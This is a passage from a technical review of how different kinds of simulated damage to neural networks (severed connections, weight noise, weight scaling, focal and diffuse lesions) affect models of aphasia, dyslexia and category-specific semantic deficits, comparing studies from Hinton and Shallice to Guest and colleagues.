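Similar items can obscure this difference. The 1986 volume describes a simulation in which the localist Jets and Sharks network had no information about the occupation of Lance, who is a burglar. Lance's other properties partly activated the units of men who resembled him, and since these men were all burglars, the network supplied the right occupation. It would also do so if the connection between Lance's unit and the burglar unit were severed. Experimenters should therefore test facts that an item does not share with similar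 items. Ken, for instance, is the only Shark in his twenties, so no other man's unit can fully replace his when the network receives those two properties.

#### Losses among similar items

A near miss such as "dog" for "cat" does not distinguish a local code from a distributed one, as Dell's model shows. A better test is whether the same lesions make both "cat" and "dog" unavailable. In the three-copy network with 80% of its units removed, each word survives 49% of lesions. Because no two words share a unit, both words in a given pair survive about 24% of lesions. If two words shared nearly all their units in a distributed code, this figure would be close to 49%.

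Lambon Ralph applied a similar test to JS. JS's success with one set of pictures predicted his success with another when the names were related in both meaning and sound, as with "cat" and "rat", but not when they were related only in meaning ("cat" and "dog") or only in sound ("cat" and "cap"). Lambon Ralph concluded that a distributed model with graded damage explained the results best.

The results are evidence against the loss of independent word units. They are weaker evidence against word units in general, because "cat" and "rat" share features and phonemes in a network like Dell's. Damage to those shared layers could affect both words even though each has its own unit. In an artificial network, experimenters can remove this ambiguity by damaging only the word layer.

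#### Variation between lesions

If a network represents each of 100 words with one unit, removing any 50 units leaves exactly 50 words. Which words are lost depends on which units are removed, but accuracy is always 50%. With three copies of each word and 80% of the units removed, accuracy averages 49%, with a standard deviation of only about 2 percentage points.

Accuracy varies more when items tend to fail together. For M items with mean accuracy a, its variance between lesions is

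a(1 − a)[1 + (M − 1)r]/M,

where r is the average correlation between the outcomes for two items. With 100 items and a mean accuracy of 50%, the standard deviation is 5 points if r is zero and 23 points if r is 0.2. In the three-copy network, r is slightly below zero, because when the number of removed units is fixed, every copy that one word keeps is a copy that some other word loses.

Large variation between lesions of the same size is therefore evidence against each item having its own independent units. Small variation is harder to interpret, because a distributed network may also respond similarly to every lesion if it is far from collapse and each unit averages over hundreds of connections. Repeating the comparison at several severities is more informative, because as a distributed network with feedback approaches its limit, some lesions may leave nearly every item intact while others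 of the same size destroy nearly all of them.

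## What each kind of damage does to the signals in a network

The tests described so far assume that random units are removed. Other kinds of damage change a network's signals differently, and most of these differences appear in the input to a single unit.

### The input to a single unit

Suppose a unit receives activations x₁, x₂, ... through weights w₁, w₂, .... Its input is h = Σwx, summed over all the units that send to it. Let H be this input in the intact network. After a random lesion, h depends on chance, so it has a mean and a variance over all possible lesions. The mean shows whether the damage weakens the input overall. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, shows how much the input differs from one lesion to the next.

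If an experimenter severs each connection with probability q, a connection with weight w and input x contributes wx with probability 1 − q and 0 otherwise. Its contribution has mean (1 − q)wx and variance q(1 − q)w²x². Because the connections fail independently, the means and variances add up over the connections. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) describes the same operation in language models, where each weight in the damaged component is multiplied by a random 0 or 1.

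Additive weight noise with mean zero and standard deviation s leaves a unit's mean input at H and gives the input a variance of s²Σx². This variance does not depend on the original weights, because small and large weights receive the same amount of noise. Multiplicative noise changes each weight in proportion to its size, so the input variance does depend on the weights. When a sending unit's activation is zero, noise on its outgoing weights has no effect, but noise on the activation still reaches the receiving unit through those weights.

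| Damage | Mean input | Variance of the input | Errors in different receiving units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severing a share q of connections | (1 − q)H | q(1 − q)Σw²x² | Independent |
| Removing a share q of sending units | (1 − q)H | q(1 − q)Σw²x² | Linked |
| Additive weight noise, standard deviation s | H | s²Σx² | Independent |
| Multiplicative weight noise, standard deviation m | H | m²Σw²x² | Independent |
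| Weight scaling by a factor g | gH | 0 | No random error |
| Activation noise, standard deviation t | H | t²Σw² | Linked |

The equivalence between severing and weight noise in a Hopfield network extends to the input of any unit. Severing a fraction q of the connections gives the input the same mean and variance as scaling all the weights by 1 − q and then adding multiplicative noise with variance q/(1 − q), the value that Mimura and colleagues also give. Severing 20% of the connections therefore corresponds to weakening every weight by one fifth and then adding multiplicative noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

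Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, applied multiplicative noise with standard deviations from 1.1 to 2.0 to the weights of a picture-naming model. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) also reports this range. By the same conversion, noise of this size on all of a unit's incoming weights lowers the signal-to-noise ratio as much as severing 55% to 80% of them would. It also reverses the sign of 18% to 31% of the weights it affects.

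Yang and colleagues preferred this noise to pruning or zeroing partly because it is graded and partly because they consider it a plausible analogue of the uniform weakening of connections in Dell's model of naming. The table gives little support to the analogy, because uniform weakening lowers the mean without adding variance, while multiplicative noise adds variance without changing the mean.

Another method overwrites weights with new random values. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) compares this method, which it calls scrambling, with setting a unit's output to zero, which it calls silencing. A silenced unit sends nothing, while a scrambled unit sends a signal unrelated to what it learned, so the units that receive it lose its contribution and gain noise. For example, if a share q of a unit's incoming weights take new values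 with mean zero and variance v, the mean input falls to (1 − q)H, as it does after severing, but the variance is higher by qvΣx².

#### Biases

Modellers usually leave biases intact when they damage a network, which can make a lesion more harmful than its percentage suggests. Suppose a unit has an input of 4 and a bias of −2, for a total of 2. Severing 20% of its connections lowers the input to 3.2 on average and the total to 1.2, a loss of 40%.

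Intact biases also affect weight scaling. Guest and colleagues describe scaling as equivalent to lowering the gain, which is the steepness of the function that turns a unit's total into its activation. The two are equivalent only if the bias is scaled by the same factor. In the example, halving the weights brings the total to 0, while halving the gain has the same effect as reducing the total to 1.

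### Errors that many units share

Severing a fifth of a unit's incoming connections has the same effect on that unit as removing a fifth of the units that send to it. The two kinds of damage differ when several units receive from the same senders. Severing affects each receiving unit's connections separately, so the units' errors are independent, whereas removing a sending unit takes its contribution away from all the units it fed at the same time.

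Two training methods differ in this way. *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect* (Wan, Zeiler and colleagues, 2013) contrasts dropout, which sets random activations to zero, with DropConnect, which sets random weights to zero. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) treats a related form of dropout, which multiplies activations by random factors, as correlated weight noise. Multiplying a unit's activation by a factor is the same as multiplying all its outgoing weights by that factor.

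Shared errors matter because later layers cannot average them away. Suppose 100 units all receive the same 25 active inputs through equal weights, and a later unit takes the mean of the 100. Severing 20% of the connections gives each of the 100 units a random error of 10% of its mean input. These errors are independent, so the error in their mean is only 1%. Removing 20% of the sending units instead gives all 100 units the same error, so the mean is still off by 10%. Real weights differ between receiving units, which makes the errors less alike, but they still come from the same few missing units.

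### An item with many features and an item with few

The kind of damage can also determine which items suffer most. In an idealised example, two items each give a unit a total input of 4, one through 25 active inputs and the other through 42. These are roughly the numbers of features that artefacts and animals have in one of the training sets Guest and colleagues used to simulate semantic memory. Every active input is 1 and each item's weights are all equal, so the weights are 0.16 for the item with 25 inputs and about 0.095 for the item with 42.

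| | 25 active inputs | 42 active inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean input after severing 20% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Standard deviation after severing 20% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Relative error after severing 20% | 10% | 7.7% |
| Mean input with additive noise of 0.2 | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation with additive noise of 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Relative error with additive noise of 0.2 | 25% | 32% |

The richer item is more robust to severed connections but less robust to noise added to the weights. It depends less on any one connection, so the losses from severing average out better. But it also has more active connections, and each one adds the same amount of noise, however little it contributes to the signal.

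The kind of damage can determine which item fails more often. If the unit must receive at least 2.5 to respond correctly, severing 20% of the connections makes it fail on the sparser item in 1.7% of lesions and on the richer one in 0.5%. With additive noise, it fails on the sparser item 6.7% of the time and on the richer one 12.4%.

Multiplicative noise does not produce the reversal. Its effect is smaller when the weights are smaller, so the richer item does better, as it does after severing. An experimenter who reports only "weight noise" leaves out whether the noise was multiplicative, which may determine the result.

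The reversal also depends on holding the total input at 4 for both items. Training gives some reason to expect this, since the unit for an item's name has to reach about the same activation whether the item has many features or few. But if every input instead had a weight of 0.16, the richer item's total input would be 6.7, and additive noise would produce a relative error of 19% for it and 25% for the sparser item. The richer item would therefore withstand both lesions better. Real networks probably lie somewhere between these cases. The calculation also ignores the unit's need to distinguish the item from similar ones.

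### Severing connections also removes inhibition

For the two items above, severing has nearly the same effect as a general weakening of the network because all their weights are positive, but this is not true in every case. With 2,500 equal positive inputs the match would be almost exact, since severing 20% of them would lower the total input by a fifth, with a random error of only 1%.

Most trained networks also have many negative weights, which let units inhibit one another. Suppose a unit receives 50 active inputs with weights of +0.2 and 30 with weights of −0.2. The positive inputs add up to 10 and the negative ones to −6, so the total is again 4. Severing 20% of the connections lowers the mean to 3.2, as before, but the standard deviation is now 0.72, which is 22% of the mean. In about one lesion in ten, the unit receives more input than it did in the intact network, because it lost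 more inhibition than excitation.

Weight scaling and severing differ even more when a unit's inputs are balanced. If 40 positive and 40 negative inputs cancel exactly, scaling them all by any factor leaves the total at zero. Severing connections nearly always moves the total away from zero, upwards as often as downwards, and may activate a unit that should be silent.

Guest and colleagues found that between 43% and 54% of the weights in their semantic network were positive, depending on the layer. They concluded that "dimming", other modellers' term for the effect of severing, describes it badly, and that weight scaling would be a more natural way to dim a network. Even with this near balance of positive and negative weights, severing is not equivalent to noise. Where an item's input is well above zero, its positive contributions outweigh its negative ones, so severing lowers the input on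 average.

### Frozen damage and fresh noise

Lasting damage, such as weight noise, can produce the same average accuracy as activation noise that changes at every step. Suppose damaged networks fail on an item 7% of the time on average. With weight noise, 7% of the networks could fail on it every time while the rest never do. With activation noise, each network would fail on 7% of presentations.

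Testing a network twice on the same items can distinguish frozen damage from fresh noise. Frozen damage produces the same answers both times, provided nothing else in the network is random, while fresh noise produces different ones. Guest and colleagues make this point about patients who tend to give the same response to the same picture, right or wrong. Weight noise models such patients better than activation noise does. Averaging a network's output over 100 presentations reduces the random error from fresh noise by a factor of about ten, which helps recover the right answer, but it does not reduce frozen errors.

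If an experimenter draws activation noise only once and keeps it, each sending unit's activation shifts by a constant. Each receiving unit then gets the same extra input for every item, which is equivalent to a change in its bias. But frozen weight noise changes the input by an amount that depends on which sending units are active, so the change varies from item to item.

Noise that is redrawn at every update would keep an attractor network from settling. Guest and colleagues therefore thought activation noise less suitable for their semantic network and used it only in a model that produces sequences of actions.

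### Scattered and clustered damage

All these formulas assume that damage falls at random over the whole network, but a stroke destroys one region of the brain and leaves the rest intact. Small (1991), in *Focal and Diffuse Lesions of Cognitive Models*, called this focal damage, and called damage to many separate elements over a wide area diffuse. Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause of diffuse damage. Small objected that modellers took care to give their networks a plausible anatomy and then damaged them in implausible ways. For example, one model of aphasia simulated damage by adding noise to its connections. This is a diffuse lesion, but aphasia typically follows focal damage such as a stroke.

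Small proposed describing a lesion by its targets, how the experimenter selects them and what happens to them. The targets can be units, weights or activation functions. The experimenter can select them by location or by value, for instance all negative weights or all weights below a certain size. The experimenter can then delete, weaken or strengthen them, reset them to an earlier value, or add noise to them.

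"Location" in this scheme can mean a place in a drawing of the network, a layer, or the part that performs some mental function. Small thought that the first meaning, although it sounds arbitrary, might be the most faithful to a stroke, because strokes follow the blood vessels rather than the boundaries between functions. He also pointed out that removing some hidden units is focal only if the units are physically next to each other. In many artificial networks, every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, so shuffling the units together with their weights changes nothing, and no unit has neighbours. Clustered damage in these networks has to mean damage to a layer, a module or a group of units with related functions.

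Small compared focal and diffuse damage in a network that receives an image and reports which object it shows and where the object is. Separate groups of hidden units handle the two tasks. Focal damage to either group mainly impaired that group's task. Diffuse damage impaired both tasks, but object recognition more. This resembles early Alzheimer's disease, in which problems recognising objects tend to appear before spatial problems, and Small suggested that the disease could produce this pattern without selectively damaging one region. However, he averaged over lesions of several kinds and sizes, so the result does not show whether the spread of the damage or something else about the lesions was responsible. *Category-specific semantic deficits in focal and widespread brain damage* describes a model in which different types of features occupy different places, and reports that both localised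 and widespread damage can produce deficits confined to one category.

#### Area, shape and number

In *Patterns of damage in neural networks*, Ruppin and Reggia worked out how the geometry of a lesion affects a memory network. They placed 1,600 units on a square grid and gave each one 60 incoming connections, mostly from nearby units. The network resembled Hopfield's but stored patterns in which only a few units were active. To make a lesion, they silenced all the units in an area, then measured how well the surviving units recalled the patterns.

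Units far from a focal lesion lose none of their inputs, while those at its edge lose many. Ruppin and Reggia therefore assumed that a large lesion impairs the survivors only within a border of fixed width. The area of this border depends on the length of the lesion's edge, and for a lesion of a given shape it grows with the square root of the area destroyed. If a lesion destroys a fraction f of a network with A units, the survivors' performance falls by roughly

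k√f / ((1 − f)√A),

where k depends on the network. The same fraction of damage therefore does less harm in a larger network. With four times as many units, the loss is half as large.

The same reasoning explains the effects of a lesion's shape and of the number of lesions. A square lesion of 16 by 16 units destroys 256 units and has an edge of 64. A rectangle of 32 by 8 has the same area and an edge of 80, only a quarter longer. Sixteen separate squares of 4 by 4 also destroy 256 units, but their edges add up to 256, four times that of the single square. The simulation results were consistent with this. Stretching a lesion made recall slightly worse, and splitting it into several parts did much more harm.

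Scattering the lost units at random always did more harm than a single focal lesion of the same size. Many of the connections a focal lesion destroys run between two lost units, so their loss does not affect the surviving units. Scattered damage removes inputs from nearly all of them. But when 512 units were lost, several separate holes could do more harm than random scattering, even though the surviving units had lost fewer connections. Ruppin and Reggia's rule for the number of lesions does not explain this, and it stops working once each hole is small compared with the reach of the connections.

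The measure makes focal damage look mild in one respect because it excludes the destroyed region. Excluding it is reasonable for a memory in which every pattern extends over the whole grid. But in a network like Small's, where a region has its own task, a single focal lesion can abolish that task while the surviving units still work perfectly.

### Equal percentages are not equal doses

To compare two kinds of damage, an experimenter first has to make them equally severe. Otherwise a difference in the deficit profile might reflect only that one network had more damage. Damaging the same percentage of connections and hidden units does not make the damage equally severe. In a network with one hidden layer, each path from an input to an output runs through two connections and one hidden unit, so severing 20% of all connections leaves 64% of the paths intact, while removing 20% of the hidden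 units leaves 80% of the paths intact.

Experiments also show differences between kinds of damage. *Neural Erosion* (2024) reports that deactivating units did no harm at first but caused a marked decline past a threshold, whereas pruning connections lowered performance steadily from the start. At a small percentage, pruning would look more harmful, but this might reflect the scale used to measure damage more than the kind of damage. Guest and colleagues had to use very different ranges for a single network. They severed between 2.5% and 50% of its connections, but scaled its weights only by factors between 0.75 and 0.55, because outside that range the network named nearly everything or nearly nothing.

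The effect of severing a given percentage of a network's weights depends on which weights are severed. *Modeling cognitive deficits following neurodegenerative diseases and traumatic brain injuries* (2016) reports large differences between image-recognition networks with the same share of severed weights. Severing the largest weights first was roughly the worst case, and severing the smallest first was roughly the best. This may be because the formula for the variance depends on the sum of squared weights. If weights follow a normal distribution around zero, the smallest fifth by magnitude accounts for only 0.4% of that sum, and the largest fifth for 65%.

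One remedy is to match the lesions on overall accuracy. The experimenter adjusts the severity of each kind of damage until the networks get the same share of items right, then compares which items they get wrong. In the example with 25 and 42 inputs, severing 20% of the connections produces an average failure rate of 1.1% over the two items, as does additive noise with a standard deviation of 0.111. After severing, the failure rate is 1.7% for the sparser item and 0.5% for the richer one, while with noise the rates are 0.3% and 1.9%. Unlike in the earlier comparison, a difference in overall severity cannot explain these results.

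In the image-recognition networks, accuracy hardly changed at first, then dropped steeply and levelled off near guessing. Lesions of very different severity can therefore produce the same accuracy in either flat part of the curve, so accuracy is a poor guide to severity there. Yang and colleagues describe their damage by its effect on accuracy, which fell by 5 to 10 percentage points at the mildest settings and to between 10% and 25% at the most severe. These figures at least show which part of the curve they covered.

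The alternative is to match the kinds of damage by how much they change the output. The experimenter gives the intact and damaged networks the same inputs, measures how far their outputs differ, and adjusts the severity of each kind of damage until the average difference is the same for each. This works even when the damage hasn't changed any answers. But a large change in output may be harmless. For example, halving every output doesn't change which one is highest, so the answer stays the same. A much smaller change can still cause an error if it puts a wrong answer ahead of the right one.

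The measure also mixes systematic and random changes. For the item with 25 inputs, severing 20% of the connections changes the unit's input by 0.86 (root mean square), mostly because the input falls from 4 to 3.2. Additive noise with a standard deviation of 0.17 causes an equal change, but all of it is random. Many modern networks rescale the activations in each layer to a standard size, which can undo much of the systematic fall but not the random error. Two lesions that match before rescaling may therefore not match after it, so the experimenter has to choose where in the network to measure.

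Researchers can also equate lesions on one task and compare their effects on another. Guest and colleagues describe a study of semantic memory in which the modellers set the amount of damage so that the network matched each patient's score at pairing words with pictures, then examined how well it named things. This keeps the scores used to equate the lesions separate from those used to compare them. But one patient in each group had a perfect score on the pairing task, so any amount of damage too small to cause an error would fit those patients' scores.

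## Comparing kinds of damage in models of brain injury

In the early 1990s, modellers who tried several kinds of damage on the same network mostly found that the kind of damage made little difference, even though the arithmetic of a single unit suggests that severing connections and adding noise to weights should harm different items.

### The same reading errors from different lesions

Much of this early work concerned deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. People with deep dyslexia make semantic errors, such as reading "river" as "ocean". According to *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993), they also make errors based on how words look, have more trouble with some parts of speech than with others, and read concrete words better than abstract ones. Nearly all known patients have all of these symptoms, which is puzzling if each comes from damage to a different component.

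Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an attractor network*, trained a network with feedback connections to map a word's letters to its meaning. They damaged it by removing a small share of its connections or units, or by adding noise to its activations. The damaged network made both visual and semantic errors. Plaut and Shallice extended the work by comparing severed connections, removed units and weight noise, and found that all three produced equivalent deficits.

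Their explanation is based on attractors. In the intact network, the meaning of each word is an attractor with a basin around it, the region of states from which the network settles into that meaning. The letters only have to start the network somewhere in the right basin. "Cat" and "dog" have neighbouring basins because their meanings are similar. "Cat" and "cot" have different meanings but similar letters, and they start the network from nearby states because networks tend to turn similar inputs into similar activations. Damage shifts the boundaries between basins, so "cat" may end up in the basin of "dog", a semantic error, or in that of "cot", a visual error. Training laid out the basins before the damage, so any damage that shifts the boundaries at random should produce the same kinds of error.

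The location of the damage did make a difference. According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, the model produces the core mix of errors, with biases that depend on where the lesion falls. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* reviews the clearest case, which Plaut published in 1995. Plaut's network learned to read 40 words, and a small group of "clean-up" units helped its meaning layer settle. Severing connections from the letters to the first hidden layer mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while severing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired the reading of concrete ones. Abstract words had fewer active features of meaning, so they relied less on the clean-up units. Two patients show the same contrast. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones.

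### Rules and exceptions

Bullinaria and Nick Chater compared kinds of damage more systematically, using networks trained on a rule and its exceptions. Reading English also involves both, because most words follow regular spelling rules but some, such as "pint", do not. One patient, KT, read all the regular and invented words in a test but only 47% of the irregular words. Another, WB, read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. Many psychologists took this double dissociation as evidence of two separate routes for reading, one for rules and one for stored words. If lesions of a single network could produce both deficits, the double dissociation would be much weaker evidence for two routes.

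The network in Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, had 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs. Its rule was to copy the eight input values, each 0 or 1, to the outputs. If the first four values were all 1 or all 0, however, it had to flip the last three. This gave 224 items that followed the rule and 32 exceptions. Some of the strongest dissociations they found in one network were these:

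| Damage | Errors on rule items | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling all weights by one factor | 0% | 96.9% |
| Rescaling weights at random | 37.1% | 100% |
| Weight noise | 21.4% | 84.4% |
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50% |
| Removing a different hidden unit | 50% | 25% |
| Severing one connection | 0.4% | 50% |
| Severing a different connection | 41.5% | 0% |

In the table, every lesion that affected all the weights did more harm to the exceptions, and only removing one particular unit or connection produced the opposite deficit. Taken at face value, this is a double dissociation within one small network. Although the network had twice as many hidden units as it needed, a few had so much influence that removing just one of them could ruin many answers. Bullinaria and Chater did not think these units performed any identifiable function.

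In 1995 they compared five kinds of damage in larger networks: scaling the weights, subtracting a constant from them, adding noise to them, removing hidden units and severing connections. The rule items now survived better than the exceptions under all five, and lesions no longer destroyed the rule while sparing the exceptions. They attributed the remaining differences between kinds of damage to chance. They concluded that weight scaling in a large network approximates the other kinds of damage with the least random variation.

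Bullinaria explains the result by how far each item's total input is from the threshold at which the answer becomes wrong. During training, items that follow the same rule push the weights in the same direction, so their totals end up far from the threshold. Exceptions need weight changes that oppose these, so their totals end up closer to it. Severing connections, removing units and scaling weights all shrink the totals towards zero, while weight noise shifts them randomly. With each kind of damage, the items that started nearest the threshold tend to cross it first.

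Small networks don't follow this pattern because a single hidden unit's contribution to an output unit can be larger than the total input. Suppose an output unit has a total input of 1, with +3 from one hidden unit and −2 from all the others. Removing that hidden unit leaves −2 and reverses the answer, even if the item seemed safe. Bullinaria found many such contributions in a network with 30 hidden units and very few in one with 100. He estimates that avoiding these reversals can require tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

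The items may also partly explain why different kinds of damage gave similar results. In the 1993 network, rule items and exceptions both averaged four active inputs out of eight. They differed mainly in their distance from the threshold, and this difference changes the effects of all kinds of widespread damage in much the same way.

#### Adding word frequency

In real languages, irregular words also tend to be common, and common items are learned better. In *The Role of Frequency in Modeling Double Dissociations*, Gonnerman, Harm and Andersen repeated the 1995 simulations but gave the items the frequencies of English past tense verbs, then removed hidden units or severed connections. In rare cases, even networks with 600 hidden units lost the rule items and kept the exceptions.

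Bullinaria later obtained a similar result in a network with 100 hidden units, 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones. When each irregular item appeared about 30 times as often as each regular one, light damage mostly destroyed regular items and heavy damage mostly destroyed irregular ones. The relative rates at which the two groups declined also depended on whether he removed hidden units or severed connections. He stresses that the double dissociation required a careful balance between frequency and regularity. Languages may provide a similar balance, because rare irregular words tend to become regular or drop out of use.

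When items differed only in regularity, the kind of damage made no important difference in large networks, but it began to matter when a second property of the items counteracted the effect of regularity. The next group of modellers studied animals and artefacts, which differ in several properties at once.

### Dimming and distortion

Lambon Ralph, Lowe and Rogers (2007), in *Neural basis of category-specific semantic deficits for living things*, made the strongest claim that different kinds of damage have different effects. They compared herpes encephalitis with semantic dementia, a progressive disease that destroys knowledge of words and objects. Both diseases usually affect the front of both temporal lobes, though not exactly the same regions. People with semantic dementia generally have similar trouble with all categories of things, whereas people who have had herpes encephalitis often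 have more trouble with living things. Lambon Ralph and colleagues proposed that the two diseases damage one system in different ways, whereas other researchers had attributed the contrast to the location of the damage.

They used a "hub-and-spoke" network that Rogers and colleagues introduced in 2004. It has one set of units for names, one for visual features such as having two legs, and one for verbal facts such as being found in Australia. All three connect in both directions to a central hub, whose units also connect to one another. The network learns to use any one set to fill in the other two for an object. Given a robin's visual features, for example, it should activate the robin's name and the facts about it.

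Severing connections in this network impaired the naming of animals and artefacts about equally, which resembled semantic dementia. Adding noise to the weights impaired the naming of animals more, which resembled herpes encephalitis. Lambon Ralph and colleagues called the effect of severing "dimming" and the effect of noise "distortion". Dimming should remove the details that distinguish similar representations in every category, so a robin and a sparrow might both be represented only as birds. Distortion mixes up similar representations. It should harm animals most because they share many features and have few distinctive ones, so their attractors lie close together.

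The explanation is incomplete. If dimming makes neighbouring concepts merge, it is unclear why it would spare animals, which have the closest neighbours.

### One network with two sets of items

Guest and colleagues tested the claim with the same kind of network. They did not have the 60 items Lambon Ralph and colleagues had used for training, so they could not repeat the original simulation exactly and used two other sets of items. McClelland had distributed the first set, P1, with a teaching version of the model. Guest and colleagues generated the second, P2, from a template in the 2004 work that gives the probability of each feature for each category. For instance, the first visual feature has an 80% chance of being present in a bird or mammal and never occurs in the other categories.

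Each set has 48 items and 216 possible features, including names. The items are divided equally among birds, mammals, fruits, tools, vehicles and household objects. In both sets, items are most similar to others in their own category, and animals are more similar to one another than to artefacts. Under the theory, either set should have worked.

Guest and colleagues trained 20 networks on each set, differing only in their random starting weights. To test naming, they held an item's visual features on for two cycles, then released them and let the network run for five more. The most active name unit counted as the answer if its activation exceeded 0.5. They then damaged the networks by severing connections, adding noise to the weights, removing hub units or scaling the weights, with ten lesions of every network at each severity. They drew the noise from a uniform distribution whose range grew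 from ±0.05 to ±1. All biases stayed at −2.

For each kind of damage they drew one curve for animals and one for artefacts, and measured the area between them. A positive area means that artefacts survived better, and a negative one that animals did. The first two columns of results are 95% confidence intervals:

| Damage | P1 | P2 | 20 versions of P2, mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
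| Severing connections | −0.001 to +0.007 | −0.022 to −0.016 | −0.012 (0.006) |
| Weight noise | +0.068 to +0.079 | +0.014 to +0.026 | +0.039 (0.019) |
| Removing hub units | +0.001 to +0.014 | −0.019 to −0.006 | −0.006 (0.017) |
| Weight scaling | +0.007 to +0.014 | −0.017 to −0.011 | −0.007 (0.008) |

The areas depend on the range of severities tested, so comparisons along a row are safer than comparisons down a column.

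With P1, the original finding held. Severing connections did not clearly impair one category more than the other, and noise impaired performance on animals more than on artefacts. With P2, noise still had a greater effect on animals, though the gap was smaller, and severing connections now impaired performance on artefacts more. The severing result is the opposite of the usual pattern in herpes encephalitis and does not fit semantic dementia either. It resembles the pattern in the rarer patients who have more trouble with artefacts, such as some with tumours at the back of the left temporal lobe.

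Two kinds of network-wide damage were therefore enough to produce a double dissociation between animals and artefacts in the P2 networks. These networks had no separate components for the two categories, but a clinician who saw only the two deficits might well have inferred them.

Weight scaling harmed animals more with P1 and artefacts more with P2. According to one passage in the article's discussion, scaling impairs artefacts more with both sets, but the interval for P1 lies entirely on the side of zero that indicates greater harm to animals. Removing hub units also harmed animals more with P1 and artefacts more with P2, though the effect for P1 was very small.

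#### How far the results generalise

The intervals for P2 cover the variation between 20 networks that learned the same 48 items, but not the variation between sets of items. To check whether P2 was typical, Guest and colleagues generated 19 more sets from the template and trained one network on each of the 20 (last column of the table). For severing and noise, the mean is about two standard deviations from zero, so most sets from the template should show an effect in the same direction. For removing hub units and scaling weights, the mean is within one standard deviation of zero, so another set could easily have shown no effect or the reverse, even though the intervals for P2 looked decisive here too.

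The length and speed of training made no qualitative difference. With P2, the results were the same when Guest and colleagues trained for four times as many rounds, when they doubled the learning rate and halved the number of rounds, and when they halved the learning rate and doubled the number of rounds.

#### Problems for dimming

Positive and negative weights were nearly balanced in these networks, so random severing removed inhibition almost as often as excitation, which makes it a poor match for dimming. Weight scaling is a much closer match. If dimming explained why semantic dementia affects all categories alike, scaling should have harmed animals and artefacts equally, but it did not do so with either set.

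### Richness and similarity

The items in P1 and P2 differ in how many features they have. Birds and mammals average about 42 features in P1 and 36 in P2, while artefacts average about 25 and 26. Birds and mammals also resemble other members of their own category more closely in P1. To separate the effects of richness and similarity, Guest and colleagues built further sets, which they describe in the article's supplement:

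| Set | Features of animals and artefacts | Similarity between items | After severing | After weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5 | Animals have more | None beyond chance | Artefacts worse | Both about equal |
| P6 | Meant to be equal | Among artefacts only | Artefacts worse | Artefacts worse |
| P7 | Animals have more, by a wider margin than in P1 | Animals more alike than in P2 | Artefacts worse | Animals worse |
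| P8 | Animals have more, about as in P1 | Animals more alike than in P2 | Both about equal | Animals worse |

P5 suggests that richness alone protects animals against severing, as expected if an item with many inputs depends less on each one. Under noise, the richer animals had no advantage. In the single-unit example, the richer item was predicted to do worse under noise, but in P5 animals did worse only in sets where they also resembled one another.

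P6 suggests that similarity makes items vulnerable to both kinds of damage. But the domains were not perfectly matched. Judging by the sizes of the item patterns, animals in P6 still had about 30 to 34 features and artefacts about 24 to 29, so severing may have harmed artefacts partly because they had fewer features. This matters less for the noise result, since having more features did not protect animals from noise in P5.

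Together these effects account for the difference between P1 and P2. When connections are severed, the richness of animals helps them and their similarity hurts them. These effects roughly cancel in P1, but richness has the larger effect in P2. Weight noise leaves only the harm from similarity, so animals do worse with both sets. The even decline that Lambon Ralph and colleagues took as the sign of dimming would then be a coincidence, produced by training items for which the two opposite effects are about the same size.

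Guest and colleagues expected P7 to behave like P1, because they had added shared features to make animals more alike. But the additions also gave animals more features, and severing still harmed artefacts more than animals. P8 reproduced the P1 results after they reduced the number of features. The main article attributes this success to the richness of animals, but animals were also more similar to each other in P8 than in P2, and P7 shows that greater richness is not enough by itself.

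#### Are attractors necessary?

The average crowding of attractors cannot explain why severing had different effects in the P1 and P2 networks. A small distortion can more easily move a network from one attractor to another when they are close together, but animal attractors were only slightly more crowded than artefact attractors, and by nearly the same amount in both sets. In the P1 networks, the average distance between two animal attractors was 4.08, against 4.20 for two artefacts. In the P2 networks, the distances were 4.24 and 4.35.

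In the supplement, Guest and colleagues also tested a network with no feedback and so no attractors. It had 216 inputs, 64 hidden units and 216 outputs, and they trained 300 copies on each of the sets P1 and P2. Weight noise again did more harm to the identification of living things, and severing did more harm to that of artefacts. Sensitivity to the kind of damage therefore does not require attractors. They think the important property may be that the network has to compress 216 features into 64 hidden units.

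This test also indicates that architecture matters. With P1, severing affected both domains equally in the hub-and-spoke network but harmed artefacts more in the network without feedback. The comparison is imperfect because the networks also had different learning settings, and the hub-and-spoke test scored only names while the test without feedback scored the identification of whole items.

A contrast between living things and artefacts is not always enough to make the kind of damage matter. In 2000, Tyler and colleagues published a smaller model of the same contrast, with 24 input features, 20 hidden units and 16 items. When Guest and colleagues rebuilt it, severing and noise produced much the same deficits until more than about 75% of connections were severed. At that point the intact biases dominated the output. With every connection gone, the network gave the same answer to every input,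 always a living thing, because the biases reflected how common each feature had been during training. Adding feedback to this model changed little.

The same model was sensitive to the range of its random starting weights, a detail that modellers often leave out of their reports. Under severing, one measure of the difference between animals and artefacts reversed as damage increased. The range of starting weights affected the severity at which this happened, and when the range was ten times as wide, the reversal disappeared.

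### Making tea and coffee

Guest and colleagues then studied a model in which the kind of damage mattered much less. Botvinick and Plaut published it in 2004 to explain everyday slips of action and action disorganisation syndrome, in which brain damage leaves people unable to organise familiar tasks. Patients may leave out steps, repeat them or add irrelevant ones.

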